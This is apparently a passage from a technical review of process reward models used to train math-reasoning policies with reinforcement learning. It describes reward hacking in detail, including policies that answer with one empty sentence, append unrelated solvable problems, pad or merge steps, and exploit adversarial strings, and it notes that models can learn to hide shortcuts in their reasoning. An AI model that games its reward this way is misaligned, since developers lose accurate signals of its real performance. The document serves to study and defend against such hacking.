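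Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total depends only on the problem, so it changes the reward for every solution to that problem by the same amount, regardless of correctness or length. The best policy under the answer reward therefore remains the best.

In the fraction problem from the first section, the chance of success starts at 0.80. The faulty solution moves it to 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.10, and the potential then drops to zero at the end. With no discounting, the shaping rewards are 0, +0.05, +0.05, −0.80 and −0.10, which total −0.80. A correct solution might go through 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 before the same drop to zero. Its shaping rewards also total −0.80, so the two solutions' total rewards differ only by the answer reward of 1.

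Most PRM rewards don't have this form, so Forbes and colleagues convert them. Their simpler method subtracts the solution's average process reward from each step's reward. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4 become 0.525, 0.425, −0.975 and 0.025, which add up to zero. A second method raises the process reward of every right solution to match that of the best right one. It lowers a wrong solution's reward only if its total would otherwise equal or exceed that of the right solutions.

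They tested both on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions with steps labelled +1 or −1. When the labels were simply added to the answer reward, 3.2% of the solutions had a wrong answer but the highest total for their question. With either new method, none did. With Delta, the fix that Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, 13.5% did. The comparison is slightly unfair to Delta, because a right answer was worth only 1 here. In the original method it was worth 5, so the difference between two first steps could not outweigh it.

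The test confirms the algebraic result that only right answers can have the highest total if the process rewards in every solution add up to zero. Because the test involves no training, it doesn't show whether a policy learns faster or reasons better with the converted rewards.

The guarantee is also limited to the best possible policy, and a finite training run may stop far from it. A misleading potential can still slow learning or leave the policy stuck in a poor pattern.

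Keeping the guarantee also limits what the PRM can contribute. With no discounting, if training credits a step with its own reward and all later ones, the same cancellation makes its return $c - \Phi(s_{t-1})$. The potential depends only on the text before the step, so it can't favour one choice of step over another. On average the policy gets the same updates as it would from the answer reward, and the PRM serves only as a baseline that makes them more or less noisy. A good baseline reduces the noise, but on a problem the policy never solves, the PRM can't help the policy learn which wrong attempts came closer.

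Finally, the guarantee applies to any policy that is optimal under the answer reward, even one that recalls every answer and invents the reasoning. Such a policy would still be optimal after shaping.

### Partial credit with a ceiling

A gate or a guarantee loses most of the signal on problems the policy can't solve. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, kept some of it by giving wrong answers limited credit. They prompted a 32B model to look for five milestones in solutions to one AIME problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The milestones are worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so later progress earns more.

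Fixed rules then override the judge. The right answer, 117, always gets a base reward of 1. The answer 118, which comes from counting the point (0, 0) twice, gets 0.6. Since the milestones also add up to 0.6, no wrong answer can earn more than that. A solution that keeps repeating itself without reaching the right answer loses 0.3, because policies often restate early steps to earn the credit again. A solution without a final answer box loses 0.5, so PURE's "Thank you." would earn nothing.

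Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9% on this problem. Training with the answer reward alone raised it to 10.2%, and training with partial credit raised it to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues trained and tested on the same problem, with milestones written for it, so the result shows that accurate partial credit can lead a policy to solutions it rarely finds by chance, but not that a general PRM would be accurate enough.

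Another of their runs shows the risk. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a copy of the model to avoid the right answer. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6 while its accuracy stayed at zero. Clay and colleagues see this as partial learning, and the policy may well have relearned most of the method, but it counts as hacking under the two-curve test. A right answer would have earned more because of the ceiling, but the policy never found one.

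### Gaming among right answers

In control experiments, Tan and colleagues replaced the rubric score with the length of the solution and kept everything else the same. The accuracy of these runs on OlympiadBench, given in the table, shows how much of the protection comes from the gate and how much from the judge.

| Signal added to the answer advantage | Peak | Step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
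| Rubric score, right answers only | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Length, right answers only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Length, all answers | 43.1% | 1.7% |
| Random score (three levels), right answers only | 42.4% | 37.4% |

Rewarding length in all solutions made the policy collapse. Rewarding it only in correct solutions prevented the collapse, but accuracy still ended up a few points lower. If a policy learned to exploit the judge's scoring of correct answers, the rubric score could have a similar effect to the length reward, and an early rise in accuracy would hide the problem for hundreds of steps.

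It's hard to tell whether this had begun under PAPO. Three annotators gave the same score as the judge to 94.6% of 332 right-answer solutions, but those solutions came from the base model, which had never trained against the judge. By the end of training, PAPO's solutions had grown to about 4,600 tokens. Among problems that both policies solved, 47.7% of its solutions included an explicit check of the answer, compared with 22.7% for the answer-reward policy. Some of that checking is surely useful, since accuracy rose too. Repeating the human comparison on the final policy's solutions would show whether the judge's scores still matched the annotators'.

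A policy that can recall the answer passes the gate, and the process score then rewards it for a derivation that the judge rates as convincing. The easiest way to earn that reward may be to learn the reasoning properly, or it may be to write more plausible justifications for the recalled answer. Accuracy can't distinguish the two, so the two-curve test would not detect this kind of hacking.

A gate also needs an answer key for every problem where process scores can count, whereas PURE avoided collapse for 500 steps with keys for only a tenth of its problems. A proof or an open-ended question may have no final answer to check.

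## From September 2025: training on process scores without an answer key

Developers need a reward that works without an answer key to train a policy on tasks with no checkable final answer, such as writing proofs. This is the hardest test for process scores because no other reward corrects the PRM's mistakes. PURE's process-only run and the PAPO run that relied on a rubric judge both collapsed. From September 2025, other groups reported even faster collapses, but also runs that ended with better results than training on answer keys.

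In most of these experiments, only the policy's reward lacked an answer key. The PRMs had usually learned from human step labels, from answer keys for other problems or from a stronger model's judgements. The researchers also used known answers to measure accuracy, which is how they noticed the failures.

### A perfect score for an empty sentence

The starkest failure is in *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a PRM's scores as reward. It tested two open PRMs. Skywork's 1.5B PRM estimates the chance of success, so its score for the last step served as the reward for the whole solution. Qwen's 7B PRM looks for the first wrong step, so its lowest step score served as the reward.

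With Skywork's PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so the lowest step score stayed high.

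The researchers also measured how much of the Skywork gain came from style. They took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the starting policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the rephrased solutions. The share of the gain that disappeared with the original wording is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

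For comparison, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the score of a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. The trained policy had evidently learned to use wording that the PRM scored highly.

The paper attributes the other 57% to content because it survived rephrasing. But accuracy on the training problems barely moved, so the policy probably learned to write content that the PRM overrates, in addition to wording that it overrates. The share due to hacking could therefore be much larger than the 43% due to wording.

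The choice of problems makes these runs less informative about PRMs in general. A 1.5B policy can solve very few AIME problems, so it had little accuracy to gain even from a perfect reward. Accuracy might have stayed almost as flat in a control run trained on the answer reward, so the stall under Skywork's PRM is ambiguous by the two-curve test. The result with Qwen's PRM is much clearer, because an empty sentence shouldn't get full marks on any problem. But a policy that could already solve many of its training problems might have earned high rewards with correct solutions and never settled on that sentence.

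### What the robustness tests missed

The same researchers tested 7B PRMs from Skywork and Qwen on edited solutions from ProcessBench. Four kinds of edit kept the mathematics the same, and four either introduced a problem or removed the question. The table shows the average change in score.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing, reordering, more words or fewer words | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
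| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs rightly ignored the harmless edits, but they often missed the harmful ones. An unrelated question should make any solution worthless, yet the average score fell by only 0.32 or 0.20. (The paper's text describes Skywork's PRM as the better of the two at noticing a swapped question, which is hard to square with these averages.)

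*Reward Under Attack* concludes that current PRMs detect fluent writing instead of verifying reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for Qwen's PRM, because changing the numbers in the question lowered the score it gave by 0.85, even though the solution was just as fluent.

The researchers also used the PRMs' own gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed AIME solutions. Against Skywork's 1.5B PRM, the best string raised the average from 0.24 to 0.95. It also raised the average of eight solutions not used in the search from 0.31 to 0.92. The effective strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". Skywork's 7B PRM was much more resistant, and its average on the unseen solutions rose only from 0.32 to 0.38. For Qwen's PRM, the 100-token string lowered the average slightly.

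So the PRM that best resisted this search was the one that gave an empty sentence full marks after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, but the policy exploited the PRM by leaving the solution out. A developer who relied on the search would have picked the wrong PRM for this training setup.

### The labels shape the exploit

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026) reports both failures and successes, and its comparisons help explain the difference. The researchers trained a PRM without human labels or answer keys. They took solutions from PRM800K, discarded the labels, and used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, to judge where each solution first went wrong.

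The method places a plus or minus sign after each step and reads off how probable the language model finds it. Let $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ be the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. The score for the claim that step $j$ is the first error is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model's probabilities of a plus for each step are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Naming the third step as the first error scores log(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), or log 0.50. Calling the whole solution correct scores log(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3), or log 0.22, so the third step is the better guess.

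The researchers scored about 13 solutions together, so that earlier ones served as examples for later ones, and trained the PRM to choose error positions with a high joint score. This procedure could also be hacked, because the joint score became misleadingly high when every solution received the same verdict, such as "no errors". They added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of the verdicts fall into such a pattern.

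They then compared this PRM with a supervised one, trained from the same model on the same solutions but with PRM800K's human labels. Each PRM supplied the rewards in PURE's training code, which assigns credit to steps using the minimum score. Training ran for up to 532 updates, with three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Answer reward alone | Supervised PRM alone | Unsupervised PRM alone |
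|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | collapsed too early to test | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8% (before collapse) | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | collapsed too early to test | 48.6% (before collapse) |

Both Qwen2.5-Math policies finished training on the unsupervised PRM, and no run showed signs of hacking. These runs lasted about twice as long as PURE's process-only run with the same 7B policy. This is good evidence against the claim that a frozen PRM always fails in an ordinary training run, although a run of several thousand updates could still fail. Training on the supervised PRM collapsed within 50 updates with the 7B Math policy and after several hundred with the 1.5B one.

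With Qwen2.5-7B, the policy hacked both PRMs. After about 30 updates with the supervised PRM, it began to write empty or nearly empty replies. With the unsupervised PRM, hacking began around update 100, when the policy started writing one correct opening step and stopping. Asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that 2n − 7 must equal 3 or −3 and went no further, and the PRM scored this reply 0.99.

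To find the cause, the researchers trained a third PRM with the supervised method on labels that the unsupervised PRM had produced. The empty replies disappeared, and the policy instead wrote its whole solution as one long step. This is much less harmful, and the printed example reaches the right answer. Because the third PRM shared the supervised PRM's training method but not its labels, the labels seem to determine which exploit the policy finds. The experiment doesn't show why the human labels led to empty replies.

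The unsupervised PRM isn't especially good at finding errors. Its F1 score on ProcessBench averages about 48, compared with 57.5 for the PRM in PURE's original experiments. A PRM's skill at locating wrong steps is therefore a poor predictor of how long it can be used as a reward before it gets hacked.

These runs also cast doubt on PURE's remedy. In the original experiments, adding answer rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented collapse for 500 steps. Here the same mixture failed with the supervised PRM on all three policies, and the 1.5B policy started hacking sooner with the answer rewards than without them. Whether the remedy works may depend on the PRM.

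### Why overrated steps do the most damage

An empty reply gets a high score because the PRM is biased toward high scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces this bias partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A PRM that learns to classify steps one at a time can do well on such data by favouring the label "correct". On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, Qwen's PRM accepted 69.3% of wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of correct ones.

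Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong steps is worse than rejecting right ones. They prove this for choosing among many samples from a fixed policy. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are right and $\alpha$ the share of wrong solutions that the reward model accepts. If it accepts every right solution, the chance of picking a right one approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

as the number of samples grows. If 20% of solutions are right and the model accepts half of the wrong ones, accuracy can never exceed 33%, however many samples the developer draws. If the model instead rejects half of the right solutions but accepts no wrong ones, accuracy approaches 100%.

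Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because the policy learns to produce the overrated steps more often. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for a step by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the step's reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a step by 0.5 makes that factor about 148 times larger. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value in many of the runs described here, the penalty offers almost no protection once the policy has found the step. Real training runs stop short of this ideal policy, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

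PRISM, the training method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, teaches the PRM to compare steps instead of classifying them. Each example contains a right step and a wrong step that follow the same partial solution, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are their scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. To create harder comparisons without new labels, the method takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as wrong because it comes too early. That expanded about 26,000 pairs to 220,000. It could also teach the PRM to penalize a capable policy for skipping routine algebra.

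PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of right steps it rejected rose to 12.7%. A 1.5B policy trained with GRPO scored 42.5% on GSM8K with PRISM and 31.2% with the original PRM. On MATH problems, it scored 15.8% with PRISM and 14.2% with the original, and PRISM did slightly worse on two other benchmarks. PRISM was probably the better reward, but Agrawal and colleagues don't report the policy's accuracy before training, so either run could have made the policy worse.

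### Rewards that can only fall

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, from September 2025, Zhang and colleagues changed what the score means. Their conditional reward model estimates $h_t$, the chance that step $t$ takes the solution beyond recovery, given that all earlier steps were sound. The chance that a solution with $T$ steps is still on track at the end is a product, and each step's reward is a logarithm:

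$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t), \qquad r_t = \log(1 - h_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log S$$

If three steps have risks of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60, their rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and −0.92. These add up to −0.99, the logarithm of a 37% chance of success. No reward is ever positive, so a policy can't gain by adding filler.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model on the *Math-Shepherd* dataset, whose labels come from sampled completions and known answers. Training raises $S$ for right solutions. For wrong ones, it lowers $S$ and raises the estimated risk at the step labelled as the first error. Without the first-error labels, accuracy on MATH problems fell from 47.0% when the model selected from eight solutions to 38.2% when it selected from 128. With the labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6%. The fall is an example of the overoptimization that Leo Gao and colleagues described, so the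 labels made this reward model harder to exploit.

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on all six benchmarks, and again excluding AIME 2024, whose results vary most.

| Reward | Six benchmarks | Without AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| PURE, process scores alone | 42.2% | 45.4% |
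| Conditional reward model | 48.5% | 49.6% |
| PRIME, with answer rewards | 44.5% | 48.1% |
| PURE, with answer rewards | 46.7% | 51.4% |
| Conditional reward model, with answer rewards | 49.7% | 52.9% |

The conditional model did best among the methods without answer rewards. Its apparent lead over PURE with answer rewards depends on AIME 2024, where it solved 13 of 30 problems and PURE solved seven. PURE with answer rewards scored higher on the other five benchmarks. Adding answer rewards to the conditional model also raised its average, so they still provided something the process scores didn't.

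The training curves are more relevant to hacking. With the standard PRM, the reward climbed quickly as the policy filled its solutions with repeated lines and accuracy fell. With the conditional model, accuracy on MATH problems kept improving and repetition stayed low. Part of this difference may arise because the conditional model's rewards are never positive, which removes the incentive to pad. The logarithm of an ordinary correctness score is never positive either, so it would have the same effect.

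Zhang and colleagues justify their reward as potential-based shaping, but the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply here, because the potential at the end of a solution is $\log S$, which varies between solutions. If the final potential were fixed, the policy would have nothing to learn from, since there is no answer reward.

The formula also gives the policy an incentive to write less. A ten-step solution with a risk of 0.05 at each step loses 0.51, while a one-step reply with the same risk loses only 0.05. The policy didn't exploit this in the reported runs, but the formula doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, the reward model would have to recognize that a reply without a solution has almost no chance of being right, and *Math-Shepherd*'s worked solutions provide little training for that.

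### Three exploits against a written check

The PRMs discussed so far output a score directly. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (*ScalePRM*, 2025) tested generative PRMs, which can explain their verdict on each step before judging the whole solution. To create training data, they had a 32B model check each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times. They took a majority vote on each step, kept one written check per solution that matched all of the majority verdicts, and trained a 14B PRM on these checks.

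Showing the checking model the right answers didn't improve the labels. In a comparison without written explanations, the PRM trained on majority votes had an F1 score of 67.5 on ProcessBench, while a PRM trained on checks by a model that could see the answer scored 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that a model that can see the answer tends to accept flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and reject sound ones when it doesn't.

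The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned on 113,000 worked solutions. The simplest version of the reward was 1 if the PRM's final verdict was "yes" and 0 if it was "no". The policy soon learned to attempt the real question and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM graded the appended solution. The reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH and AIME problems fell to nearly zero. An outcome-only version of the reward model, which gave a verdict without checking steps, also collapsed, but only after about step 400.

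A format rule stopped this by giving no reward to any reply that didn't contain exactly one marked answer section and one boxed answer, with no text after the answer. The rule would also reject "Thank you." and the lone opening sentences that other groups' runs collapsed into, so its success here suggests those groups could have prevented some of their collapses quite easily.

Rahman and colleagues found two more exploits when they added the verdicts on individual steps to the reward. One version gave 60% of the weight to the final verdict and 40% to the share of steps judged correct:

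$$R = 0.6\,y + 0.4\,\frac{k}{n}$$

Here $y$ is the final verdict, and $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct. The policy raised the share of correct steps by splitting simple calculations into many steps. In one example, a problem took 19 steps at update 80 and 39 at update 270. If two steps were wrong each time, the share would rise from 17/19 to 37/39 and the reward by about 0.02. Even this small difference can determine the update when all the final verdicts in a group agree, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. This version performed worst of the four tested.

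A more careful version, Selective Advantage, reinforces only the correct steps of solutions that the PRM accepts and discourages only the wrong steps of those it rejects. The number of steps grew here too. The PRM was worse at judging the longer solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so the method had little to select. Rahman and colleagues identify the lack of a step penalty as the weakness. Selective Advantage was still their best-performing version, scoring about three points higher than the version that used the plain verdict on a set of three benchmarks.

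The policy learned the opposite exploit, putting its whole solution into one step, under a rule from *RL Tango*. The rule gives each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps in the solution, then compares each step with every other step in the group. Suppose three solutions have ten correct steps each and a fourth has its whole argument in a single correct step. The 30 short steps earn 0.1 each and the long one earns 1, so the average is 0.129. After rescaling, the single-step solution has an advantage of about 5.5, while the first step of each other solution has about −1.8, although all four solutions are correct. Here too, the exploit appeared in runs without a step penalty.

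With the format rule and the plain verdict, training on the PRM that explained its judgements raised the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on rewards from the answer key. The lead held when accuracy was averaged over 16 attempts per problem (45.2% against 41.4%). Training on a PRM that judged the steps without explanations reached only 44.1%, so the explanations probably account for most of the advantage.

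This is the strongest result for process scores without an answer key, but the comparison with answer-key training isn't quite equal. The PRM's scores carried information from the judgements of a 32B model, much larger than the policy, while an answer key reveals only whether the final answer is right. Training also required a 14B model to write a check of every solution, and Rahman and colleagues don't compare the two methods at equal compute. Solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens, which left less room for padding than in many of the runs that collapsed.

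Other ways of training without an answer key worked badly. When Rahman and colleagues treated the most common of 16 answers as correct, the policy at first did as well as one trained with the real answer key. Training collapsed after 150 steps because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A frozen PRM at least doesn't reward an answer for being the policy's most common one.

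Their fixes also depended on noticing each exploit. Rahman and colleagues could compare the reward with accuracy because their test problems had known answers. For proofs, a developer needs another way to tell when the reward no longer reflects correctness.

### Grading whole proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that both writes and checks proofs. Checking a final answer is little help with proofs, because the question already states what to prove. Instead, a generative verifier lists the problems in each proof and grades it 0, 0.5 or 1. Human experts graded the first set of proofs, and DeepSeek rewarded the verifier for matching their grades.

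That reward also had a loophole, because a verifier could give a flawed proof the right low grade while citing a flaw that didn't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed problems exist and justify the grade, and included its judgement in the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. This result is partly circular, since the verifier had been trained on the same meta-verifier's judgements. But the verifier still predicted the experts' grades as accurately as before, so the higher score didn't come at the expense of correct grading.

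DeepSeek also has the proof writer assess its own work and rewards accurate assessments. If the policy can't fix a flaw, it earns more reward by reporting the flaw than by presenting the proof as complete. This counteracts the incentive to present flawed proofs as complete, which a PRM would create if it missed certain kinds of errors.

As the policy improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, and a frozen verifier would miss more of them. DeepSeek therefore uses more compute for checking. The verifier examines each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks the problems the verifier reports. A proof gets a low grade if enough examinations find a confirmed problem, and full marks if none do. DeepSeek then trains the next verifier on these grades, without further human labelling.

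This gives the verifier new labels as the policy changes. PRIME needed an answer key to do this. The method relies on repeated checks to find errors that a single check would miss. If every check overlooks the same mistake, the flawed proof receives full marks and the next verifier learns to accept it. The method should therefore correct occasional oversights much better than consistent ones, which are more dangerous in reinforcement learning.

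Grading the whole proof also avoids two objections DeepSeek raised to PRMs in January 2025, that steps are hard to define and that intermediate steps are hard to judge. It can also catch omissions. A proof that forgets a case may contain no false line, so a PRM that looks for wrong steps could accept all of it. An empty opening sentence also fails under whole-proof grading because it proves nothing. But a single grade doesn't show which step caused a failure, so the method gives up the finer credit assignment that first made PRMs attractive.

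The verifier grades the finished proof, not the model's thinking beforehand. Grading the thinking carries a separate risk, because penalizing a model for shortcuts that appear in its reasoning can teach it to hide them rather than stop using them.

DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. A policy that had mainly learned to fool its verifier would be very unlikely to do this well. But the training reward explains only part of the Putnam result, because the model also used a great deal of compute at test time to write and check many proofs per problem. DeepSeek also started from expert grades, used a second model to check the verifier, and retrained the verifier repeatedly. This took much more effort than the PRM retraining it had considered too resource-intensive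 in January.
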